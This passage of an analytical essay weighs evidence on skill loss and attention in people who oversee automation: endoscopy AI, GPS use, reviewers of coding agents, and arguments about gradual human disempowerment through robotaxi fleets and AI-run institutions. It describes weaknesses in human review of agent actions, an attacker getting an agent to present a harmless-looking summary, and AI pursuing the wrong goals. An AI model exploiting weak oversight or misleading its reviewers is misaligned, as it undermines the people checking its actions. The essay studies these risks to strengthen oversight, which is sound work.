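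The experienced Norwegian doctors were also a weak test of overreliance, because AI did not improve their results. Some found the software's sound signal disturbing, and doctors who mostly ignored the software had little reason to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors benefited, but they also gained practice throughout the trial, which could hide some loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

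Other evidence suggests that there is no general decline. Okumura and colleagues, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, found that doctors' unassisted detection held steady over the three years after AI was introduced, though the doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six newly trained doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later had better results. With only six doctors, individual differences could explain this result. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which combines five randomised trials, confirms that AI helps trainees while they are using it and identifies their later unaided performance as the priority for research.

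The Polish study doesn't cover trainees. If they learn to wait for a mark on the screen, they may never build the skill, and would have less to fall back on than doctors who built it and later lost it.

### Satellite navigation and spatial memory

Many more people have handed over route-finding than have used AI in a clinic. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, asked 50 regular drivers how much they had used GPS in their lives, then tested their spatial memory in virtual environments, including how well they formed a mental map and remembered landmarks. Drivers who had used GPS more did worse when they had to find their own way.

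This comparison covers a single point in time, so it cannot show that anyone's memory had declined. People who rely on GPS may stop practicing finding their own way, but people who get lost easily also have more reason to use GPS.

The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime tended to show a greater decline in spatial memory. This is better evidence of cause, since it compares each person with their earlier self. But Dahmani and Bohbot acknowledge that the group was small. With 13 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to pass the usual test of significance, and one of that size is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly zero to 0.85. The drivers also chose how much to use GPS, so those whose memory was already getting worse might have used it more for that reason.

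Later research has mostly again compared people at a single point in time. *How is GPS used?* summarises several studies in which people who depended more on GPS reported a poorer sense of direction and more anxiety about finding their way. They also did worse at imagining a scene from another viewpoint and at learning the layout of new places. Because the findings are consistent, a real link is likely, but they don't show whether relying on GPS causes these problems or results from them. Some people may use GPS because they are anxious, and may not be able to make the trip without it.

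A person can also fail to learn a route without losing any ability to navigate. Someone who has followed spoken directions to the hospital ten times may still not know the way, but might learn it quickly with the directions off. To show a loss of ability, researchers would have to randomly assign people to travel with or without GPS for some months and test everyone in an unfamiliar place before and after.

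### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Programmers use coding agents to write and test software. A coding agent may need the programmer's approval before each action, such as deleting a file, so the programmer becomes a supervisor who makes a great many small decisions.

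Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.

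Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but in a different way. A programmer who clicks "yes" to fifty requests without reading them has very little control, and less than one who lets the agent work, watches what it does and stops it when it starts changing the wrong file. In the terms used for drivers, the second programmer has moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

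This works only if she is really watching and the mistake can be undone. Interrupting an agent doesn't help after it has deleted the only copy of a database. For actions like this, requiring approval in advance gives protection that monitoring can't. Irreversible actions are probably rare. Anthropic had its own AI model classify nearly a million actions by its business customers' agents, and the model judged 0.8% of them irreversible.

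The figures also have other explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some new users may not have changed the setting yet. The study covered accounts opened after mid-September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from others from the start, and may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. Not every interruption was oversight. In 17% of cases the user stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because it had already helped enough. The study also did not measure whether people stepped in when it mattered.

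### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later test by the company, in which a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers coding work with an agent and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

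Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that people tire of confirming actions but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about the automatic check.

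An independent study, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), examined 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. It compared the earlier and later halves of each of 400 regular reviewers' records. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, while reviewers wrote fewer comments. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

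The reviewers may have stopped looking carefully, or the agents may have improved. Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because the reviewers who became most approving also cut their comments most. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, so this pattern fits both explanations. Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the passage of time, and found that experience mattered more. This gives their view some support, although they had no measure of code quality.

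*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, helps explain how a careful person can still supervise an AI agent poorly. It found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a thorough check of the finished code can miss a command that exposes a password, because the command may leave no trace there.

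The survey only partly supports Anthropic's account. Of the developers, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But those who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they used no more safeguards than others. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The developers were describing their own habits, but few people would exaggerate how careless they are.

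None of this shows that programmers are losing the ability to write code. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Their position paper draws on research into several kinds of automation, including the Polish study. For AI agents specifically, the evidence that supervisors become less attentive is much stronger than the evidence that they lose skill.

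### Practice, selective review and better alerts

Regular practice without assistance is the obvious remedy for lost skill, and Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to adopt procedures that preserve skill. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. None of these studies compared people assigned to practise with people assigned not to, which would test whether practice works.

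The Polish results suggest that practice may not be enough. If AI did cause the fall in detection, it did so even though the doctors were still doing nearly half their examinations unaided. Those examinations may have prevented a larger fall, but they gave the doctors little feedback, because a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. By practicing on recorded videos with known answers, she could see what she had missed.

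It would also be safer for patients. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of patients with AI and 31.9% before they had it. If the software accounts for the whole difference, then for every 100 examinations they did unaided for practice, they would miss such a polyp in about eight patients in whom they would have found one with AI. AI did not help the experienced doctors, so practising on patients without it would not have made them miss more.

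Selective review is meant to save people's attention by asking them only about the actions that matter most. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that asking her about everything can be less safe than asking selectively. Similarly, 65% of the developers surveyed wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code.

As a rough estimate from the test with paid testers, people would catch 17% of dangerous commands instead of 5% if being asked less often kept them as alert as they were early in a session. They would still approve five out of six dangerous commands. Selective review also depends on something else to pick out the risky actions, and reviewers cannot catch mistakes in actions they don't see.

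Better alerts might therefore do more than fewer alerts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. People can judge a plan by what the agent intends to do and why, while a single command may mean little out of context. The comparison overstates how much plans help people catch danger, since people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve some risky actions without close review, though these developers may just be more careful people.

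*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes similar methods, including reviewing plans in advance and having agents flag irreversible actions. An attacker could exploit these methods by getting an agent to present a harmless-looking summary. A good approval request would therefore show the actual command beside the agent's explanation. For a file deletion, it could list the files and state whether a backup exists.

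These remedies solve different problems. Practice can keep a doctor able to recognise an adenoma, but it doesn't make her look carefully when she is busy. A clear alert doesn't help a programmer who no longer understands the command, even if it gets her attention. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and showing them how their approval rates have changed, but no one in these studies has tried either.

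### When losing a skill matters

How much a skill matters as a fallback depends on how often people will need it because the machine has failed or is unavailable, how bad the result would be and whether the task can wait. A driver whose phone dies can read the road signs or ask for directions, so a somewhat poorer mental map usually delays her by a few minutes. A driver using partial automation may have two seconds to take over. A clinic whose AI breaks down can postpone a routine examination, but not an urgent one.

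The endoscopy figures can be used to weigh a decline in doctors' unaided performance against better results with AI. An earlier analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points, which would lift the Polish doctors' original rate from 28.4% to 36.5%. If using AI reduced their unaided rate to 22.4%, the centres would still find adenomas in more patients overall as long as they used AI in more than about 43% of examinations. At the rates the Polish centres recorded, no amount of AI use would make up the loss, because doctors using AI found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials overstate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them may have performed worse than usual without it.

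People who supervise a machine need the skill even if the machine never breaks down. A programmer who can't tell a harmless command from a dangerous one can't meaningfully approve either. A doctor has to decide whether the growth the software marked is real. But someone who follows GPS to a shop needs much less skill to check the result, because she can see whether she has arrived.

People may also value a skill for itself, as some drivers do, in which case losing it matters even if the machine never fails. Among the developers surveyed, 72% said agents made coding more enjoyable, but those who found supervision most demanding tended to be less satisfied with their work.

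Someone who enjoys finding her way around a strange city can turn off the directions when getting lost doesn't matter. Employees have less choice. A programmer who wants to write some of her own code may finish later than colleagues who use agents, and a doctor cannot turn the software off if her hospital requires it. Where safety also depends on employees' skill, the employer has its own reason to give them time to practise.

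## The argument that many small delegations reduce collective control

A programmer who writes her own code may fall behind colleagues who use AI agents, so she has a reason to start using one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that pressures like this on companies, governments and individuals at once could leave people with little influence over their society. This could happen without AI systems seeking power or improving suddenly, and each step could be a sensible decision.

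### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think it matters more that these institutions can't work without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to educate them. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

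AI could make businesses and governments less dependent on ordinary people. If software does most of the work, people who live on wages will have less to spend, so businesses will have less reason to make what those people want. The government will collect more of its tax from the companies that run the software and lose less by neglecting everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, whose governments get their revenue largely from sources such as oil and so need less from their citizens.

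Competition also encourages delegation. A company that has people check every decision is slower and has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. In the earlier robotaxi example, a supervisor in each car added $2.67 per mile, so a company that kept its supervisors would struggle against one that had removed them. Companies and workers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the next task easier to hand over.

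Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the government to correct the economy, or on voters to correct the government, can fix a problem in one place while creating a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, for example, people can still buy food, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

Many small decisions can add up to a loss of control, even if no single one is a loss of control. A passenger who takes a robotaxi today can call a taxi driver tomorrow. But if most passengers choose robotaxis for ten years, the taxi companies may close. Someone who wants a driver then can't find one, even though nobody voted to get rid of taxi drivers.

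The group describes two outcomes, both conjectural. In the milder one, people stay comfortable but direct a shrinking share of what happens. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

Oil states are the closest thing to historical evidence, but writers sometimes overstate the comparison. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia, where many citizens live comfortably but have little political say, so it fits the milder outcome better. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy. Because it was already a democracy when it found oil and still taxes its workers, it may show that strong institutions can survive when a state depends somewhat less on its citizens, but not that they would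 survive if the state barely depended on them.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of gradual disempowerment often do not distinguish between individuals losing choice, society losing the power to correct its institutions, and either loss becoming permanent.

| Claim | Example from transport | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals lose choices | A resident can't find a driver who will take her where robotaxis don't go | Records of the same people's options before and after, including any they gained |
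| Societies lose the power to correct institutions | Voters want a fleet to slow down, and no public body can make it | Public decisions that failed, compared with similar decisions before automation |
| The loss becomes irreversible | A city can't replace its fleets at any bearable cost | Serious attempts at restoration that failed, and reasons to think later ones would too |

If a country voted to ban manual driving, individuals would lose a choice, but the country would be using its collective power and could vote to repeal the ban at the next election. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control at the scale of humanity as the collective capacity "to set and reset goals". On this definition, a city that hands its transport to robotaxis keeps control as long as it can reverse the decision.

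*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a similar standard for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. This is much harder to establish than a loss of influence today. If a city kept using robotaxis for fifty years, that might be because it couldn't stop or because its residents liked them.

### A city that moves from many drivers to a few fleets

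Suppose three robotaxi companies replace a city's taxi and ride-hailing drivers, and most residents then sell their cars. The table separates what people can already observe where robotaxis operate from what might happen later.

| Question | With many drivers | With a few fleets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the speed? | Each driver | The fleet's software | Observed |
| Who picks the route? | The driver, often with an app | The fleet's software | Observed |
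| Who sets the price? | The city or a ride-hailing company | The fleet company or its booking partner | Observed |
| Who decides which areas get service? | Mostly drivers, trip by trip | The company, within its permit | Observed |
| Who can stop the cars? | Each driver, or the police one car at a time | The company or a regulator, all at once | Observed with small fleets |
| Can the city manage without them? | Other drivers fill the gap | Perhaps not | Conjecture |
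| Can it return to human drivers? | Not applicable | Perhaps only slowly | Conjecture |

Some of this concentration came before automation. Ride-hailing companies already set prices for their drivers, and in Atlanta and Austin passengers can book Waymo's cars through Uber's app, according to Mass Transit's *MN: St. Paul City Council president seeks rules around Waymo*. But a human driver can still turn down a trip, take a shortcut or join a strike. Three companies might also raise fares once the drivers have left, though that depends on whether they compete and whether a regulator limits fares.

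A public authority can direct cars more easily when a few companies control them, whether its aims are good or bad. A state could make every robotaxi obey a new speed limit overnight, which no police force can achieve with human drivers. A government could use the same power to keep people away from a protest. If three companies ran the fleets, it would need only their cooperation, rather than that of thousands of drivers, some of whom would refuse, much as soldiers sometimes refuse orders.

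### Which public authority is in charge

American cities have found that they have little control over automated driving. Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars* reports that a Colorado law passed in 2017 prevents Denver from issuing permits for robotaxis or requiring their operators to share data. The state commission that licensed Waymo classed its cars as "luxury limousines" because it had no category for automated vehicles. Waymo ticked a box to certify that its technology was safe. The city can still enforce traffic and parking rules, and Denver's airport has not yet approved Waymo's service.

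Other cities are in a similar position. Once the state has certified Waymo's driverless cars, the company only has to give Philadelphia ten days' notice before operating them there (PhillyVoice, *Waymo is a no-show at City Council hearing*, 2026). In January, San Diego's transit board voted 12 to 1 to ask California to restore cities' right to decide whether to allow driverless cars (KPBS, *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego*, 2026). The state approved Waymo's service there despite the board's protest. By September, the city council could only pass a resolution asking for more local control (KPBS, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026).

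These cities lack the power to correct a fleet because state legislators gave it to state agencies, not because of automation. Colorado's legislators did so nine years before Waymo's public launch in Denver. Legislators can also give the power back, and Denver officials expect changes to the law as early as next year. The cases therefore show power moving from cities to states, not a whole society losing it. Kulveit and colleagues would expect companies to defend such arrangements as the companies grow richer. Testing that would require tracing how much their lobbying changed what legislators did.

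Elected politicians have disagreed where cities have tried to regulate robotaxis. On 1 October 2026, the Minneapolis council voted 7 to 6 to require a human monitor with access to the steering and brakes in every robotaxi. The mayor, Jacob Frey, vetoed the rule, calling it "basically a backdoor way of banning the technology entirely", according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026). The council couldn't override the veto. In Washington, D.C., a proposed law would limit each company to 200 vehicles and charge a fee per mile to support the subway and compensate ride-hailing drivers, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos quiere regular los robotaxis* (2026).

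### When a regulator can afford to stop a fleet

State regulators can restrict a fleet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, for example, can limit how many driverless cars a company runs when public safety requires it. Companies can also restrict their own fleets. Waymo temporarily withdrew from San Francisco's motorways after its cars got stuck in crowds on 4 July and trapped shuttles carrying people home, according to News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026). The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, then had to ask the state to make companies prove that they could clear stopped cars, reroute in emergencies and cope with surges in demand.

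A regulator with full legal power to suspend robotaxis may still hesitate to use it once a city depends on them. Suppose robotaxis carry 2% of a city's trips. Suspending them all would inconvenience a few people for a few days. But if one company carried 60% of trips, suspending it would bring the city close to a standstill, so the regulator would probably issue a warning instead.

If three equal companies shared that 60% instead, suspending one would remove 20% of the city's trips. If the other two could carry a quarter more passengers than usual, they would replace half of those trips, and only 10% of the city's trips would go unserved. A limit on each company's share would help a regulator keep the power to punish any of them. It would help less if all three bought the same driving software, since a dangerous fault could then take every car off the road.

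### If manual driving disappears

A city that wanted human drivers again would need cars with steering wheels, people who could drive them and laws that allowed it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it needs 6,000 professional drivers, has 1,000 people who still drive well and can train 250 more a month. It would have enough drivers after 20 months. Those months would be very hard for a city without other transport, but the loss of manual driving would be reversible. Recovery would take longer if the instructors had retired and carmakers had stopped making manual controls.

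People can permanently lose a skill without losing control. Most people can no longer travel by horse, but this gives carmakers no special power over them, because they can buy another make of car or take a train. Similarly, a city without human drivers could discipline its robotaxi companies if it had good buses, cycle lanes or a public fleet. It would struggle to do so if the companies' cars were the only way to get around.

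*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar dependence across the whole economy. In this scenario, AI-run businesses set a pace that only more AI can match, until nobody can remove the AI from essential infrastructure without risking collapse. This is also conjecture, and transport is an imperfect model for it because a robotaxi can stop at the kerb while people decide what to do, but a power grid or a payment system has to keep running.

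### Danaher's threat of algocracy

People may also lose influence because they can't understand the decisions that govern them. In *The threat of algocracy*, Danaher (2016) uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do within it. He argues that public decisions people have to obey are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder.

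Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free shelf. The workers know that this saves space, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. That may be acceptable in a warehouse. But Danaher thinks that if similar software decided whose taxes to audit, citizens should be able to examine and challenge the factors behind its choices, even if they knew it was usually right.

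Having an official review the decisions may not solve the problem, because some software works in ways that no reviewer can follow. Where experts can follow it, ordinary citizens have to trust them, so a small group gains power over everyone else. Danaher's objection would apply even if the experts did the job well, whereas Green doubted human oversight of government algorithms mainly because people do it badly.

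Danaher's argument is about whether people understand decisions, while Kulveit and colleagues' is about what institutions need from people. Suppose a robotaxi company announces that it won't serve any district where a car earns less than $30 an hour. Everyone understands the rule, but residents of a poor district can't change it, because the company doesn't need their money. Suppose instead that a city uses software to set road charges. The charges cut delays in every district, but nobody can explain why driving on one street costs twice as much as driving on the next. The city still depends on its voters, but a resident of the more expensive street can't tell whether the charge is fair.

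Danaher's argument covers the company's rule only if a public authority adopts it, but the road charge is a clear case of what worries him. The two problems can also make each other worse, since residents who can't see how an institution reaches its decisions will find it harder to notice that it has stopped serving them.

Danaher sees a trade-off between good results and public participation, and doubts that any single remedy can preserve both. He doesn't conclude that governments should remove the algorithms. Software may catch more tax evasion than an understaffed agency, and careful design might make it less biased than officials.

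### People already delegate, and people still own the machines

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a reply on an economics blog, questions whether humans were ever in control. An airline passenger relies on pilots, engineers and regulators whose work she doesn't understand, and she is safer for it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks delegation itself is dangerous, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, who accept that control has always been partial. They worry that automation could reduce institutions' need for people, which has always limited how badly institutions could treat them.

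*The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* finds that the workings of algorithms are much less visible to outsiders than those of traditional bureaucracies. Danaher regards today's deference to experts as a compromise that people should improve on if they can.

The blog post also argues that AI systems won't all conspire against people, since Chinese and American systems are unlikely to cooperate, and predicts that checks and balances will last. But *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose control without a conspiracy. Competition between robotaxi companies keeps fares down, but it also gives every company a reason to remove its human staff.

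A more damaging objection is that humans would still own the AI systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique posted online, points out that if wages vanish, income goes to people who own capital, and governments can tax it. The leaders of powerful states and AI companies would also have strong reasons to protect their own position. The critique therefore concludes that a few people would probably end up with most of the power, provided AI systems do what their owners intend. It offers a guess that the disempowerment of everyone under those conditions is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals.

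That figure is only a guess, but the distinction is sound and fits transport well, since the fleets have human owners and the state commissions have human members. When a district gets no service, the remedy depends on whether an owner or a program made the decision, though residents may not care which it was. A society can use taxes, competition law or public ownership against owners. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership protects people for long, and cite an argument that England's landowners lost power to industrialists despite their head start. But in that case one group of people lost power to another, as one would expect if the critique is right.

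### Wider choice and regulated competition

Automation can also give people more choice. A blind man who can go out alone in a driverless car has gained some control over his life. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), which models how automation affects human welfare, leaves out tools that make workers more capable, and acknowledges that these could increase people's agency if workers shared in the gains. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that handing decisions to trustworthy AI could increase people's effective control, because it might pursue their aims more competently than they do. People could still lose collective power, since each resident could be able to reach more places while the city had less say over how people travel.

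Governments can also require every robotaxi company to pay for the same safeguard, so that no company loses business to a less careful rival. Kulveit and colleagues list measures of this kind, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue, but expect them to be stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't.

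This reply is much stronger for armies and software companies than for taxis. A company can move its programming abroad, but it can't move a trip across Denver, so Colorado can impose costly rules without losing the passengers to another country. Local transport is therefore one of the easier places to keep collective control, and if governments failed to keep it there, that would be a bad sign for the rest of the economy.

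Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, as if society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. The votes in Minneapolis and San Diego are the kind of opposition he has in mind. They support his objection because they came while robotaxis still carried a small share of trips, though neither vote has yet changed how a fleet operates.

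*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow problem leaves time to respond, so people could wait until they understand it better. Waiting is reasonable if it doesn't make the response much harder. A city can more easily demand data or limit a company's share before its residents have sold their cars. Mass Transit reported that the city council of St. Paul, Minnesota, voted 7 to 0 in October for a study meant to produce rules before any robotaxi service begins.

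### Attempts to model and measure the effect

Most of the formal work so far shows what would follow from certain assumptions. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as the share of all labour income that goes to people. It assumes that wages fall exponentially as machines do more of the work, to *e*^(−λ*a*) times their original level, where *a* is the machines' share of labour and λ sets how fast wages fall. If λ is 2, wages drop to 37% of their original level when machines do half the work. If λ is 0.2, they drop only to 90%. The collapse therefore depends on the value of λ, which someone would have to measure. The definition also ignores income from shares and other property, which the critics think would keep some people powerful.

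*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who relies on an AI adviser. Its index is what she could have achieved without the adviser minus what she can expect to achieve while relying on it, judged by her original goals. If she could have reached 8 points alone and reaches 9 with good advice, the index is −1, which means she has gained. If she comes to depend on the adviser and its advice then gets worse, she may reach only 5, and the index is 3. The model doesn't account for the adviser changing what she wants.

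Most evidence from real people is about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in people's use of AI assistants and suggests how it could spread to society. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, a growing share of important work will reflect those values less well. The usage data can show how people behave with an assistant, but not whether the effect spreads to society in this way.

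*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tested preregistered hypotheses about how citizens react when public agencies use AI. Even a favourable description of AI reduced people's sense of control, although they appreciated its benefits. This fits Danaher's worry, but feeling a loss of control is weak evidence of an actual loss, as it was in the Delft simulator, where drivers' feelings mostly did not match how they drove.

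Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring society directly, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. A city could do something similar for transport at little cost by recording what share of trips the largest fleet carries, how quickly companies obey official orders and how many residents have another way to travel. Each time a company pauses its service, the city could also count how many people reach their destination anyway. If that number fell year after year, the city would know that it was losing the ability to refuse what the companies want.
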